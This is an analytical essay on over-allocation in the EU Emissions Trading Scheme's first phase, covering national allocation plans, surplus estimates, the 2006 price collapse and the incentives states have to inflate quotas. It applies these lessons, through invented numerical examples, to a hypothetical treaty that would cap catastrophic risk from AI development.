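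Suppose a military laboratory in state X creates 10 units of risk. That leaves 40 of X's 50 units for its three developers, X1, X2 and X3. If X wants to give X1 another 5 units without taking them from X2 or X3, it must cut the laboratory's risk by 5 units or, if the treaty allows trading, buy 5 units from another state.

This works like the German budget on paper, but X could give X1 the units, record the laboratory's risk as 5, and change nothing there. Analysts can estimate transport emissions from energy statistics, but few outsiders could check a classified AI project. A treaty would therefore need either inspections of government laboratories or a fixed deduction from each national share to cover those laboratories. The deduction seems more realistic because states are unlikely to open military projects to inspectors, although it would not limit what those projects do.

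The Directive's exemption for plants used in research, development and testing would be particularly bad to copy. Such plants mattered little in a market for industrial emissions, but an AI developer may create much of its risk while training and testing a model, before it has a product.

### Where governments had discretion

Growth forecasts had the greatest influence on the cap. Suppose a state's covered plants emitted 100 million tonnes in 2001 and the government expects growth of 2 percent a year, which gives a forecast of 110.4 million for 2006. The government can issue 107.1 million allowances, 3 percent below the forecast, and describe this as a cut. If emissions actually grow by 1 percent a year, the plants will need only 105.1 million allowances, so they will have 2 million to spare without having done anything to reduce emissions.

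Schleich and Betz found this pattern in many plans. Most states planned to issue fewer allowances than their plants' projected emissions, but only a few, including Germany, Hungary and Slovenia, planned to issue fewer than their plants had emitted in the past. The forecasts for Italy, Finland and the Netherlands looked doubtful because they did not fit earlier trends. The Commission compared each total with its own annual assessments of emissions, but it prepared those assessments in close cooperation with the same governments.

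The choice of base year mainly affected each plant's share of the total. An early base year favours a firm that has since cut its emissions, because it receives allowances for tonnes it no longer emits. The Commission allowed states to let each operator replace one recent year with an earlier year of higher emissions. The drawback of an early base year is that old data are often unreliable.

Recent data had problems too. Germany had so little time that it relied on a voluntary survey of operators and checked their figures largely with automated plausibility tests. The survey also fed into the macroplan. If every operator had overstated its emissions by 1 percent, the formula would have given the covered plants about 504 million tonnes, more than the budget for all of energy and industry. The final applications had to meet stricter legal requirements, but by then the ministry had already built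 its plan on the survey.

**Adjustments for particular industries** could shift a large burden onto others, depending on how a plan defined its terms. Germany's greenhouse gas inventory for 2001 put process emissions at 24.4 million tonnes. The allocation plan counted 61 million because it included emissions from making pig iron, which exempted them from the cut. Under the narrower definition, the same formula would have given a compliance factor of about 0.979 instead of 0.9765. Steelmakers gained at the expense of other plants, while the national total stayed the same. The Directive prohibited states from unduly favouring particular firms or industries, but the ministry could cite another criterion that allowed for differences in industries' potential to reduce emissions.

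The Commission suggested that new plants could buy allowances on the market, buy them at auction, or receive them free from a reserve. It considered buying fair because owners could take the carbon price into account before building. Germany chose a free reserve anyway and exempted new plants from the compliance factor for 14 years.

The number of free allowances a new power station received depended on its technology. A coal-fired station could receive allowances for 750 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while an efficient gas-fired one received about 365. The coal plant needed more allowances to cover its emissions, but giving it about twice as many for free removed much of the incentive to build the cleaner gas plant.

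Closure rules also worked against cutting emissions. In Germany, a plant whose emissions fell below 10 percent of their earlier level counted as closed and received no allowances the following year, unless its owner transferred them to a replacement plant. The ministry did not want to pay firms a bonus for closing plants. But as Schleich and Betz point out, stopping the allocation discourages firms from replacing old plants, and transfer rules only reduce this effect.

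An AI budget would probably face the same dilemma. If a developer lost its quota when it withdrew a risky model, it would have a reason to keep the model running. If the developer kept the quota, it could use it for another risky model, and there might be none left for a new competitor.

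## How much the first plans over-allocated, and to whom

On 15 May 2006, the European Commission published each plant's allowances and verified emissions for 2005, which provided the first test of the national allocation plans. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, added up the figures for 23 member states. Governments had given the plants 2,088 million allowances for 2005, and the plants had emitted 2,007 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That left a surplus of 81 million allowances, or 3.9 percent of the total allocated.

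Later counts changed this only slightly. Kettner, Köppl and colleagues (2007), in *Stringency and Distribution in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, used more complete data and found a surplus of 4.6 percent for 2005. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, put it at about 3 percent for 2005 and 2006 together. These figures include only allowances that plants had already received. Governments also held reserves for new plants and auctions, and adding an equal yearly share of those reserves would have raised the 2005 surplus to 8 percent.

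### When a surplus counts as over-allocation

Over-allocation means that a government issued more allowances than its plants would have needed without any effort to cut emissions. A surplus alone does not prove over-allocation, because a plant can also create one by cutting its emissions. If a plant that normally emits 100 tonnes receives 95 allowances and cuts its emissions to 90, it has 5 allowances to spare. A second plant that receives 105 allowances and emits its usual 100 tonnes also has 5 to spare, but only the second plant was over-allocated.

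Ellerman and Buchner tried to tell the two apart by looking at how surpluses were spread within each country. Even under a fair plan, some plants will need to buy allowances, because they produced more than expected or because cutting emissions is expensive for them. If almost no plant in a country has to buy, the government was probably generous. Their measure for a country with an overall surplus is

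net ratio = the country's net surplus / the sum of its individual plants' surpluses

In Germany, plants with a surplus had 46.2 million allowances to spare, and the others were short by 25.3 million, which left a net surplus of 20.9 million. Dividing the net surplus by the 46.2 million gives a ratio of about 0.45. A ratio of 1 means that no plant was short. For a country with an overall shortfall, the ratio is the net shortfall divided by the total shortfall of the plants that were short, expressed as a negative number.

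The table gives each country's surplus as a percentage of its allowances. The ratios are calculated from Ellerman and Buchner's plant data. The two-year averages come from *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers* (Graichen and Graichen, 2007), a study for the European Environment Agency's research centre on air and climate.

| Country | Surplus in 2005 (%) | Net ratio in 2005 | Average surplus, 2005 and 2006 (%) |
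|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 51 | 1.00 | 45 |
| Denmark | 29 | 0.99 | 7 |
| Finland | 26 | 0.96 | 13 |
| Czech Republic | 15 | 0.99 | 14 |
| Poland | 13 | 0.98 | 13 |
| France | 13 | 0.82 | 15 |
| Netherlands | 7 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Germany | 4 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Italy | −4 | −0.34 | −8 |
| Spain | −6 | −0.31 | −7 |
| Ireland | −16 | −0.75 | −16 |
| Britain | −18 | −0.72 | −20 |

Ellerman and Buchner saw no good case that countries with a ratio below about 0.6 had over-allocated. Eleven states fell below that level, and they had issued 71 percent of all allowances. The other twelve had a combined surplus of roughly 100 million allowances, or 5 percent of the EU total, which Ellerman and Buchner took as their upper estimate of over-allocation in 2005. This is larger than the EU's net surplus of 81 million because the net figure subtracts shortfalls in countries such as Britain.

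The ratio is a useful warning sign, but it can mislead, as in Denmark. The Danish government handed out 40 percent of its three-year total in the first year. If it had handed out a third, Denmark's surplus that year would have been about 15 percent instead of 29. The summer of 2005 was also rainy in Scandinavia, so hydroelectric stations produced more electricity and conventional power stations ran less. In the dry year that followed, Danish power plants were short of allowances.

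Lithuania, Poland, the Czech Republic and France had large surpluses in both years. Two years of surpluses are better evidence of a generous plan than one year's ratio, because unusual weather or a temporary drop in production is less likely to explain them.

### What the plants would have emitted anyway

Measuring over-allocation directly requires knowing what the plants would have emitted without the market. Nobody can observe this, so economists estimate it.

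Ellerman and Buchner started from the emissions data that governments had collected for their allocation plans, which showed about 2.078 billion tonnes a year around 2002. They judged that economic growth, partly offset by the gradual fall in emissions per unit of output, would have raised emissions by 1 to 2 percent a year, to between 2.14 and 2.21 billion tonnes in 2005. Actual emissions were 2.01 billion tonnes, so the plants seem to have cut between 130 and 200 million tonnes.

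A separate calculation for each country gave a cut of 144 million tonnes. The weak point of this estimate is the starting figure, because operators had supplied much of the data and could expect more allowances if they reported higher emissions. The cuts would disappear entirely only if the reported figures were about 5 percent too high in the 15 older member states and 12 percent too high in the eight eastern European ones. Ellerman and Buchner considered errors that large unlikely. They thought a cut of about 70 million tonnes was reasonable but admitted that the number was arbitrary, and they settled on a range of 50 to 200 million.

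Their figures also allow a direct estimate of over-allocation for each group of countries. The table compares, in millions of tonnes, the 2005 allocation with both estimates of what plants would have emitted without the market.

| Group | Allowances received | Estimate from reported data | Estimate if there were no real cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 older member states | 1,651 | 1,729 | 1,642 |
| 8 eastern member states | 437 | 421 | 370 |

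The eastern states as a group issued too many allowances on either assumption, by between 16 and 67 million. The older states issued between 78 million too few and 9 million too many, so whether they over-allocated depends on how the dispute about real cuts is settled.

Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, used a statistical model based on historical industrial emissions to estimate what each country would have emitted without the market over all three years. They found over-allocation of about 280 million allowances, emissions cuts of 247 million tonnes, and 73 million tonnes of "emissions inflation", meaning emissions above the level the model predicted. Firms uncertain about future rules may have kept their emissions high because they expected their next allocation to depend on them.

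These results suggest that the market lowered emissions by 174 million tonnes overall. But an earlier version of the study, Di Maria, Anderson and Convery's *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, estimated cuts of 107 million tonnes and emissions inflation of 119 million, which implies that the market slightly increased emissions. It estimated over-allocation at 376 million allowances.

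The estimate of real cuts more than doubles between two versions of the same study, so it is hard to put much trust in it. The over-allocation figure is steadier, with the two versions implying 93 million and 125 million allowances a year, close to Ellerman and Buchner's upper estimate of 100 million for 2005. A surplus of around 5 percent above what plants would have needed anyway is therefore a reasonable working figure, though the true figure could be much lower.

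### The price collapse

The price of an allowance started at about €7 and had climbed to €29.20 by Monday, 24 April 2006. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7 and 15 percent less than their allocations, and the price fell by about a tenth. France and the Belgian region of Wallonia then reported similar surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortfall than traders had expected. By Friday the price was €13.35, down 54 percent in four days. It dipped below €10 before steadying at around €15 after the full release of emissions data in mid-May.

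This price collapse does not prove over-allocation, although people often cite it as proof. Traders had known the total number of allowances since mid-2005, when the Commission accepted the last plan, but they had not known how much the plants were emitting. Ellerman and Buchner point out that the price would have fallen whether traders had overestimated what plants would emit under normal conditions or underestimated how much plants would cut once carbon had a price.

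The high price before April is not good evidence of scarcity either. In *Market power in emission permit markets*, Hintermann (2015) found that the ten largest electricity companies held more allowances than they needed. Price manipulation could explain the excess, but speculation or caution could not. Expensive allowances can increase an electricity company's profits if they raise the price of electricity enough, especially if the company received most of its allowances free.

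The second fall was slower but took the price lower. After the warm winter of 2006 to 2007, traders generally accepted that the surplus would last until the end of the period, and by spring 2007 an allowance cost less than €1. Almost no state let firms save allowances for 2008, so spare allowances would soon be useless, and by the end of 2007 the price was close to zero. Meanwhile, contracts for 2008 allowances stayed between €12 and €25 because traders expected the next plans to be stricter.

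### Where the surplus was

Graichen and Graichen's figures can be used to divide the surplus by region and type of plant. The numbers are yearly averages for 2005 and 2006, in millions of allowances, and negative numbers are shortfalls. Combustion plants are mostly power and heating stations.

| Group | Combustion plants | Other industries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 older member states | −53.2 | 46.5 | −6.7 |
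| 10 new member states | 47.5 | 19.6 | 67.1 |
| EU | −5.8 | 66.1 | 60.4 |

In the new member states, power stations and factories both had surpluses, which suggests that governments set the totals too high. In the older states, the surplus in other industries roughly matched the shortfall at combustion plants. That looks more like a choice about who should get the allowances than an inflated total.

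But the older states balance only because of Britain, whose combustion plants were short by 42.9 million allowances a year, about four-fifths of the whole shortfall in that group. The other 14 states had a combined surplus of 34 million. Britain may not have intended all of its shortfall, since high gas prices or stronger economic activity than the government expected could have added to it.

An AI treaty could run into both problems, although this is an inference. If state X in the earlier example moved 5 units from X2 to X1, total global risk would not change, so the move would not count as inflating quotas. But a rival developer abroad might object to the move as strongly as to an inflated total.

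The differences between industries were large:

| Industry, EU average for 2005 and 2006 | Allowances (million) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Surplus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion plants | 1,456 | 1,462 | −0.4 |
| Cement and lime | 188 | 178 | 5 |
| Oil refineries | 159 | 150 | 6 |
| Glass | 22 | 20 | 11 |
| Iron and steel | 167 | 136 | 18 |
| Ceramics | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Pulp and paper | 37 | 30 | 19 |

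The figure for steel is partly an accounting error. Some steelworks pass the gas from their blast furnaces to a neighbouring power station, which burns it and reports the emissions. If the steelworks received the allowances for that gas, it appears to have a large surplus and the power station a shortfall. But the steelworks usually transfers the allowances along with the gas. Correcting for this reduces the Belgian steel surplus from 37 to 5 percent and turns the shortfall at Belgian combustion plants into a small surplus.

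Graichen and Graichen find the same problem in Sweden and the Netherlands. Without all three countries, the steel industry still has a surplus of about 13 percent, so the accounting problem exaggerates the surplus but does not explain most of it.

Allocations also differed widely between competing firms in the same industry. Steelmakers had a surplus of 7 percent in Germany, 29 percent in Spain and 56 percent in Poland. Sartor, Lecourt and Palliere (2013), in *Free allocations in EU ETS Phase 3*, think leaving allocation to member states made practical sense at first, given the politics and the short deadline. They also note that it allowed governments' different rules to distort competition.

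Small plants did better than large ones. Kettner and colleagues divided the plants into three groups by size. The smallest 7,270 plants produced about 5 percent of emissions but had a net surplus equal to 2.5 percent of all EU allowances. The largest 185 produced half of the emissions and had a net shortfall equal to 2.2 percent of allowances. The grouping method may explain some of this difference. If the groups are based on actual emissions, as the study's headings suggest, a plant that barely operated in 2005 would count as small and would also have a surplus.

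Large power stations account for the shortfall in the top group, since the largest plants in other industries had a net surplus. Small plants also had the most uneven results, probably because officials lacked the time to study each one. The mistakes tended to give small plants too many allowances, so together these plants had a surplus. Graichen and Graichen counted 6,536 plants with a surplus of up to 100,000 allowances and 2,407 with a shortfall of up to that size.

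### Were governments shielding their industries?

The usual explanation is that governments protected industries with foreign competitors and let power stations bear any shortage of allowances. Power stations have few competitors outside the EU and can pass the cost of carbon to their customers. Kettner and colleagues suggest that this is why steel, paper and similar industries received so many allowances. Graichen and Graichen report that business associations put strong pressure on the governments writing the plans. Even Ellerman and Buchner, who are cautious about the word over-allocation, consider the generosity to industry arguably intentional.

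Spain fits the pattern best, with combustion plants 18 percent short and steel 29 percent in surplus. Italy fits it less well, because makers of cement, steel and paper were short as well as power stations. British and Irish cement makers also had small shortfalls.

Protecting exporters hardly explains France's allocation. Its combustion plants had a surplus of 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for steel and 1 percent for cement. Combustion plants in Poland, France, the Czech Republic and Germany had the four largest absolute surpluses of any industry in any country. Governments did not need to give power stations so many allowances just to protect exporters, although some combustion plants are boilers that supply factories.

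Favouring exporters was also legal as long as the allowances came from other plants. Britain could therefore be generous to its paper mills, which had a surplus of 31 percent, without breaking the rules or raising its total.

#### Lobbying in Germany

The most direct evidence on lobbying comes from *Public Interest vs. Interest Groups* (Anger, Böhringer and Oberndorfer, 2008), which compared a large sample of German firms to see whether those with powerful industry associations received more allowances. Neither a powerful association by itself nor the threat of layoffs made a significant difference. But large emitters received more if they were both heavily exposed to the new rules and represented by a powerful association.

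This is good evidence that lobbying influenced who received allowances, but large, well-organised industries may also have had better technical arguments. Germany's exemption for pig iron, for example, could have been a favour to steelmakers or could have reflected a real difficulty in cutting those emissions.

A comparison of firms within one country also cannot show whether lobbying raised the national total. The favoured firms may have received allowances that would otherwise have gone to other German firms. Germany's surplus was only 4 percent, and its total was slightly below Ellerman and Buchner's estimate of what its plants would have emitted anyway, though that estimate would be too high if the reported baseline was.

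#### The other explanations

Real cuts in emissions probably explain little of the industrial surplus. Kettner and colleagues thought it unlikely that the market had led firms to make new investments in its first year, and extremely unlikely that cement makers had reduced production at such low carbon prices. Most firms could do little more than run their existing equipment better. Some power stations could switch to cleaner fuel, but power stations as a group were short of allowances, so their cuts would mainly have reduced that shortfall. Energy Risk's *Is the EU ETS working?* also attributed the 2005 surplus more to generous allocation than to real cuts. Its evidence was that more than 60 million allowances were still left over in 2006, when emissions rose by about 1 percent.

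Mild weather also explains little of the 2005 surplus. It was a factor in Denmark and Finland, but Ellerman and Buchner describe that year's weather elsewhere as adverse, which should have raised emissions and reduced the surplus. Mild weather did affect the whole market in the winter of 2006 to 2007.

**Poor baseline data** is a more plausible explanation, although officials compared the firms' reports with other records. The surplus was largest in eastern Europe, where the records were worst, and among small plants, which officials had probably checked least. If this is the explanation, firms inflated their own quotas and governments failed to notice.

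**Optimistic growth forecasts** may not fully explain the over-allocation. Output in the eight eastern states grew by about 15 percent between 2002 and 2005, yet their plants' emissions were 7.8 percent below the reported baseline. If the forecasts were wrong, forecasters probably underestimated how quickly these countries were reducing their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output.

Schleich and Betz had doubted the forecasts of three countries, but only two of them, Finland and the Netherlands, ended up with surpluses. The third, Italy, had plants that were 8 percent short overall in the first two years. The Commission had not yet approved Italy's total when Schleich and Betz assessed it, so the final total may have been stricter.

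The data largely rule out weather as the main cause of the surplus and make real emissions cuts an unlikely explanation for steel or paper. It is much harder to tell from the data whether the surplus came from bad forecasts and poor records or from deliberate favour, because a government that wanted to help its firms could have produced the same surplus by accepting a high forecast or leaving a doubtful baseline unchecked. Better evidence of favour would be a government that used a higher growth forecast in its allocation plan than in its own budget.

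In the older member states, deliberate favouritism best explains much of the industrial surplus, because the surplus was far larger for traded goods than for power and remained after the correction for blast furnace gas. In the new member states, general leniency seems more likely. Every new state with a Kyoto target was already emitting less than that target in 2005, so its government could be generous to all its plants at little cost to itself.

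If governments did want to protect their industries, free allowances may not have helped much. *Firm Performance and Employment in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (Anger and Oberndorfer, 2008) found that German firms with more allowances relative to their emissions did not have significantly different revenue or employment. Economic theory can explain this. A steelmaker that uses a free allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so making another tonne of steel costs the same however many allowances the firm received. Extra allowances raise its profits but give it little reason to produce more or hire more people.

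## Why a state gains by inflating its firms' quotas

Economic theory explains why a government with perfect forecasts and no lobbyists might still over-allocate: its own country keeps most of the profit from extra allowances, while other countries suffer most of the harm. Neither the theory nor the EU data can show whether governments over-allocated by mistake or on purpose.

Economists worked out this reasoning for pollution. Applying it to AI is an inference, and the numbers below are invented.

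### A state that counts only its own harm

In the earlier example, states X, Y and Z have shares of 50, 35 and 15 units, where one unit is a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, each unit does an expected $10 million of harm a year, whichever state permits it.

Permitting risk also brings benefits, because developers can train larger models and release them sooner. The benefits shrink as a state permits more, since developers use the first units for their most valuable projects. Let the benefit of one more unit, in millions of dollars, be

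marginal benefit = 20 − 10q/q*

where q is the number of units the state permits and q* is its correct share. At q = q* the next unit brings a benefit of 10, exactly the harm it does to the world. Beyond that point, each unit costs the world more than it brings in.

But the state does not bear the whole 10. If a fraction s of the worldwide harm falls on its own people, it stops where

20 − 10q/q* = 10s

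which gives q = q*(2 − s). A state that bore all the harm would choose its correct share, and one that bore none would choose twice as much.

The table shows what happens if X bears 40 percent of the harm, Y 30 percent, Z 10 percent, and countries without developers the other 20 percent. A country's net gain is its benefits minus the harm it bears, in millions of dollars a year.

| State | Correct share | s | Units it chooses | Net gain at correct shares | Net gain if all three inflate |
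|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 0.4 | 80 | 350 | 288 |
| Y | 35 | 0.3 | 59.5 | 225 | 180.25 |
| Z | 15 | 0.1 | 28.5 | 125 | 131.25 |
| Other countries | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −200 | −336 |
| World | 100 | 1 | 168 | 500 | 263.5 |

The three states permit 168 units against a budget of 100, and the world loses almost half of its net gain. Z inflates its firms' quotas the most relative to its share because it bears the least harm.

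X and Y are in a prisoner's dilemma. If X alone inflates its firms' quotas, it gains 90, because its developers earn another 210 and its own people bear only 120 of the extra harm. The same is true whatever the others do, so X inflates even if it expects Y to do so too. But if both inflate, both end up worse off than if everyone had kept to the correct shares.

Z, by contrast, is slightly better off when everyone inflates, so it would refuse an agreement on the correct shares unless someone compensated it. X could easily do so, since it gains 62 from the agreement and Z loses only 6.25.

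### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, each unit does the same harm however much risk already exists. If each additional unit does more harm as the total grows, each state chooses slightly fewer units when the others choose more. Suppose the harm from one more unit is a tenth of the total number of units, so that it is still 10 at the correct total of 100. The three states then choose about 152 units in total instead of 168.

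A more important assumption is that each state keeps all the benefits of its developers' work. AI products have foreign customers, who gain from them too. If a state keeps only a fraction b of the benefits, it chooses

q = q*(2 − s/b)

and inflates only if it keeps a larger part of the benefits than of the harm. If X kept 60 percent of the benefits, it would choose about 67 units, and if it kept 40 percent it would choose exactly 50. This is a serious qualification, although a government that wants domestic jobs, tax revenue or military advantage from AI will probably value the benefits at home far more than those abroad.

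A government has good reason to be careful about a catastrophe that could kill its own citizens, which is why X stops at 80 units and not at 100. But X weighs only its own citizens' deaths against its own gains, so even if a catastrophe killed everyone on Earth, X would leave most of the victims out of its calculation.

### When states want to be ahead

So far each state cares only about its own benefits and harm. Suppose it also values being ahead of its rivals, and gains 2 for every unit by which its own total exceeds the average of the other two. Each state then adds another fifth of its correct share, which gives

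- X: 90 units
- Y: 66.5 units
- Z: 31.5 units

or 188 in total. Z has now passed the point where more risk helps its economy at all, and it takes the last units only to keep up.

This rivalry doesn't benefit the three states as a group. If all of them expand, their gains and losses in relative position add up to zero, but the extra risk remains, and the world's net gain falls to 107.5.

Economists have studied similar behaviour in environmental policy. *Enforcement and Environmental Quality in a Decentralized Emission Trading System* (D'Amato and Valentini, 2008) summarises work in which national regulators relax their rules to give domestic firms an advantage in foreign markets. *The Case for International Emission Trade in the Absence of Cooperative Climate Policy* (Carbone, Helm and Rutherford, 2008) simulates how five countries and regions, including the United States and China, would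 set their own carbon allowances. In the simulation, some of them chose their allowances mainly for the effect on the prices of the goods they traded, not for the effect on the climate.

### Trading can make it better or worse

Letting states sell spare units may not lower the total, even though buying a unit is often cheaper than going without it. Helm (2003), in *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, showed this for emissions trading when countries choose their own allowances. Countries that care more about pollution usually choose fewer allowances once they can trade, but countries that care less may choose more, and their increase can outweigh the reduction.

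D'Amato and Valentini (2011), in *A Note on International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices*, restate Helm's model and add a central body that chooses every country's allowances. When countries choose separately, the market price of an allowance equals the average harm that one more allowance does to a country. When the central body chooses, the price equals the sum of the harms to all countries. With 25 identical countries, the price under separate choice would be a twenty-fifth of what it should be.

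If we leave out the rivalry and apply their condition to X, Y and Z, the price equals the average harm from one more unit. That unit harms X by 4, Y by 3 and Z by 1, so the price is about 2.7. A global body would aim for a price of 10.

| State | Units chosen without trade | Units chosen with trade | Units used after trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| Y | 59.5 | 57.3 | 60.7 |
| Z | 28.5 | 42.7 | 26 |
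| Total | 168 | 173.3 | 173.3 |

With trading, X and Y issue fewer units and buy some from Z, which issues 50% more units than before because it can now sell them. This raises the total slightly, as Helm warned it might.

In their 2011 note, D'Amato and Valentini also found that the countries, choosing separately, would issue too many allowances even if pollution never crossed a border. When one country issues more allowances, their price falls everywhere, and firms in other countries pollute more. Unlike a central body, a national government has no reason to take that extra pollution abroad into account.

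Carbone and colleagues are more optimistic, because agreements to trade in their simulations achieved almost twice the emissions cuts that self-interested countries made without trade, and more than half of the ideal cuts. The best agreements were small ones that paired western Europe with a cheap seller such as China. The simulations assume that China places no value on protecting the climate, so without trade it has no climate reason to limit its emissions. With trade, it limits its allowances to keep the price high, much as a monopolist would. Additional sellers weaken this effect because they compete with each other.

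*International emissions trading with endogenous taxes*, a 2010 working paper from Statistics Norway, finds that an international market would mainly redistribute income and have little effect on emissions.

The optimistic result depends on a buyer willing to pay a lot for other countries' restraint. Carbone and colleagues assumed that western Europe valued a one-tonne cut in carbon at $300, but they admitted that there are no widely accepted estimates of such values. There are none for AI risk either, so trading does not seem a dependable way to prevent states from inflating quotas.

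### Fixing the total first

Suppose the treaty fixes the total at 100 units and someone enforces that limit, so any extra units for X must come from another state. The table compares two ways for X to go from 50 units to 60, with figures again in millions of dollars.

| | Effect on X | Effect on Y | Effect on Z | Effect on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total rises to 110 | +50 | −30 | −10 | −20 |
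| The total stays at 100 and Y gives up 10 units | +90 | −114 | 0 | 0 |

Many countries each lose a little if the total is open, and perhaps none will think the loss worth a diplomatic dispute. But if the total is fixed, Y loses more than X gains and has a strong reason to object.

Bad shares still do harm under a fixed total. If X wins this argument, the world is worse off by 24, compared with only 10 if the total had been raised by 10 units instead, because Y needed its units more than X did. Most of this waste would disappear if Y could buy the units back. But a fixed total prevents the much larger loss of 236.5 that occurs when all three states choose freely.

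States are also still tempted to exceed their shares. At its correct share, X gains 10 from one more unit and bears only 4 of the harm, so each unit it can hide is worth 6 to it. A hidden unit is worth 7 to Y and 9 to Z. If inspectors discover one hidden unit in four, the penalty per discovered unit must be at least 24 to deter X and 36 to deter Z. A state could also appear to stay within its share by scoring its developers' risk leniently.

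Rivalry makes hiding units more attractive, adding 2 to each of those figures. But it also gives rivals a stronger reason to look for hidden units. For each unit X hides, Y loses 3 from the extra risk and another 1 from falling behind.

### The case for local knowledge

The usual argument for letting states allocate quotas, despite their strong incentive to cheat, is that national governments know their own firms better than a distant authority does. Malueg and Yates (2009) tested this argument on the EU carbon market in *Strategic Behavior, Private Information, and Decentralization in the European Union Emissions Trading*.

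In Malueg and Yates's model, each state divides its fixed Kyoto amount between the plants in the carbon market and the rest of its economy. The alternative is for the EU to make this division for every state. Total emissions are the same either way, so Malueg and Yates compare only the cost of meeting the limit.

Cutting one more tonne costs γ − μn outside the market, where emissions are n, and θ − λt inside it, where emissions are t. The slopes μ and λ are the same in every state, but γ and θ differ. Each government knows its own γ and θ, while the EU knows only their averages and their variances, U for γ and T for θ. Δ is the expected cost when states decide minus the expected cost when the EU decides, so it is negative when letting states decide is expected to cost less.

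#### If governments do not try to influence the price

Suppose first that governments know each other's costs and take the market price as given. Then

Δ = −(U/2μ) × (m − λ/(μ + λ)) − T/(2(μ + λ))

This is always negative, so national allocation is cheaper. Each government sets the number of allowances it gives the market so that cutting the next tonne in the rest of its economy costs the same as an allowance. Plants in the market also cut emissions until the next tonne would cost them the price of an allowance. The last tonne cut therefore costs the same everywhere, which is the cheapest way to meet the limit. The EU would have to guess how many allowances achieve this in each state.

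If governments know only their own costs, they sometimes misjudge what the price will be. The advantage of national allocation becomes smaller but does not disappear:

Δ = −(m²U + T) / (2(mμ + λ))

#### If governments do try to influence the price

A government with many allowances to sell wants a high price, so it gives its plants fewer and leaves more for households and transport. A government that expects its plants to buy allowances wants a low price, so it gives them more. With three states and equal slopes, a state whose Kyoto amount is 10 units above the average gives its uncovered sectors 2.5 units more than it would if it ignored its effect on the price.

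Let V be the variance of the states' Kyoto amounts. If governments also know only their own costs, the difference becomes

Δ = aV − bU − cT

where, with K = m²μ + (2m − 1)λ,

- a = mμλ² / (2(mμ + λ)²)
- b = m³((3m − 2)λ + m²μ) / (2K²)
- c = (2m − 1)((2m − 1)λ + mμ) / (2K²)

All three coefficients are positive, so the first term favours the EU and the other two favour the states. The table gives the coefficients when both slopes are 1.

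| Number of states | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.094 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 0.017 | 13.0 | 0.003 |

The result depends on three conditions.

If every state has the same amount, V is zero and national allocation is the better option. Governments gain more from moving the price when the amounts are more unequal. Malueg and Yates note that the amounts under the Kyoto Protocol varied widely, so they expected a good deal of this behaviour.

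If the central authority knows every state's costs, U and T are zero and central allocation is better. The less it knows about those costs, the stronger the case for leaving the decision to governments.

**The number of states.** With many states, each has little influence on the price, and the EU has more costs to guess.

Shares of 50, 35 and 15 have a variance of about 206. If the central authority is equally unsure about γ and θ, it does better than three states with these shares as long as its typical error about each is below 4. With slopes of 1, this means its estimate of what a sector would emit without any limit is typically off by less than 4 units. With 27 states and the same variance, its typical error would have to be below about 0.5.

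#### What the argument leaves out

Malueg and Yates make a good case for using local knowledge, but they do not address the worry about inflated quotas. They hold each country's total fixed, so a government that gives its plants another allowance must take it from its own households or drivers. In the AI example, their analysis would cover how X should divide its 50 units between its companies and a military laboratory, but not whether X might issue 60. They also deliberately leave out competition between countries' industries, which is the reason a government would favour an AI champion.

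This explains why their result on the number of states seems to contradict D'Amato and Valentini's. When the total is fixed, having more states helps because none of them can move the price much, but when the total is open, it makes inflation worse because each state bears less of the harm. The open-total result matters more for an AI budget, at least until someone has fixed the total and can enforce it.

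Local knowledge might also make monitoring cheaper. D'Amato and Valentini (2008) modelled two identical countries whose regulators set the number of allowances and paid to monitor firms. When local and central monitoring cost the same, national control always led to higher emissions and lower welfare than central control.

National control could still be better than central control if local monitoring was sufficiently cheaper. The paper's worked example assumes that local monitoring costs a tenth of the basic fine. Central monitoring would then have to cost about 1.5 times as much as local monitoring before national control improved welfare, and 7.5 times as much before it reduced emissions.

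Even then, emissions would be lower under national control because the central regulator issues extra allowances to make up for its high monitoring costs. The extra allowances lower the price, which makes cheating less attractive to firms. Cheaper local monitoring is therefore a reason to employ national inspectors, but it does little to justify letting governments set the total.

### Did EU governments behave as the theory predicts?

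Böhringer and Rosendahl (2008), in *Strategic Partitioning of Emissions Allowances Under the EU Emission Trading Scheme*, simulated the EU market for 2008 to 2012 with estimated costs for each country. Like Malueg and Yates, they held each state's total fixed and let governments choose only how to divide it. They compared three outcomes:

| Outcome | Total cost (million euros) | Price of an allowance (euros) | Cost of cutting one more tonne outside the market (euros) |
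|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest possible division | 305 | 3.90 | 3.90 everywhere |
| Every government tries to influence the price | 314 | 3.82 | 1.30 to 5.80 |
| The actual national plans | 8,190 | 9.51 | 0 to 451 |

If every government tried to influence the price, the total cost would rise by only about 3 percent, because sellers would hold allowances back while buyers issued more, and the two effects would nearly cancel out. The actual plans cost about 27 times as much as the cheapest division.

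Most of the older member states seem to have been too generous to the industries in the market, leaving the rest of the economy to make expensive cuts. Portugal was the extreme case, where cutting the last tonne outside the market cost 451 euros. Britain was an exception, with a cost of only 0.50 euros.

The gap makes governments' choices look worse than they were. The actual plans would have cut emissions almost three times as much as the cheapest division, because the new member states' surplus allowances stayed in sectors that did not need them. The simulation also excludes credits from outside the EU, which many governments planned to buy. But even without trade between countries, the simulated cost was 5,329 million euros, well below the cost of the actual plans.

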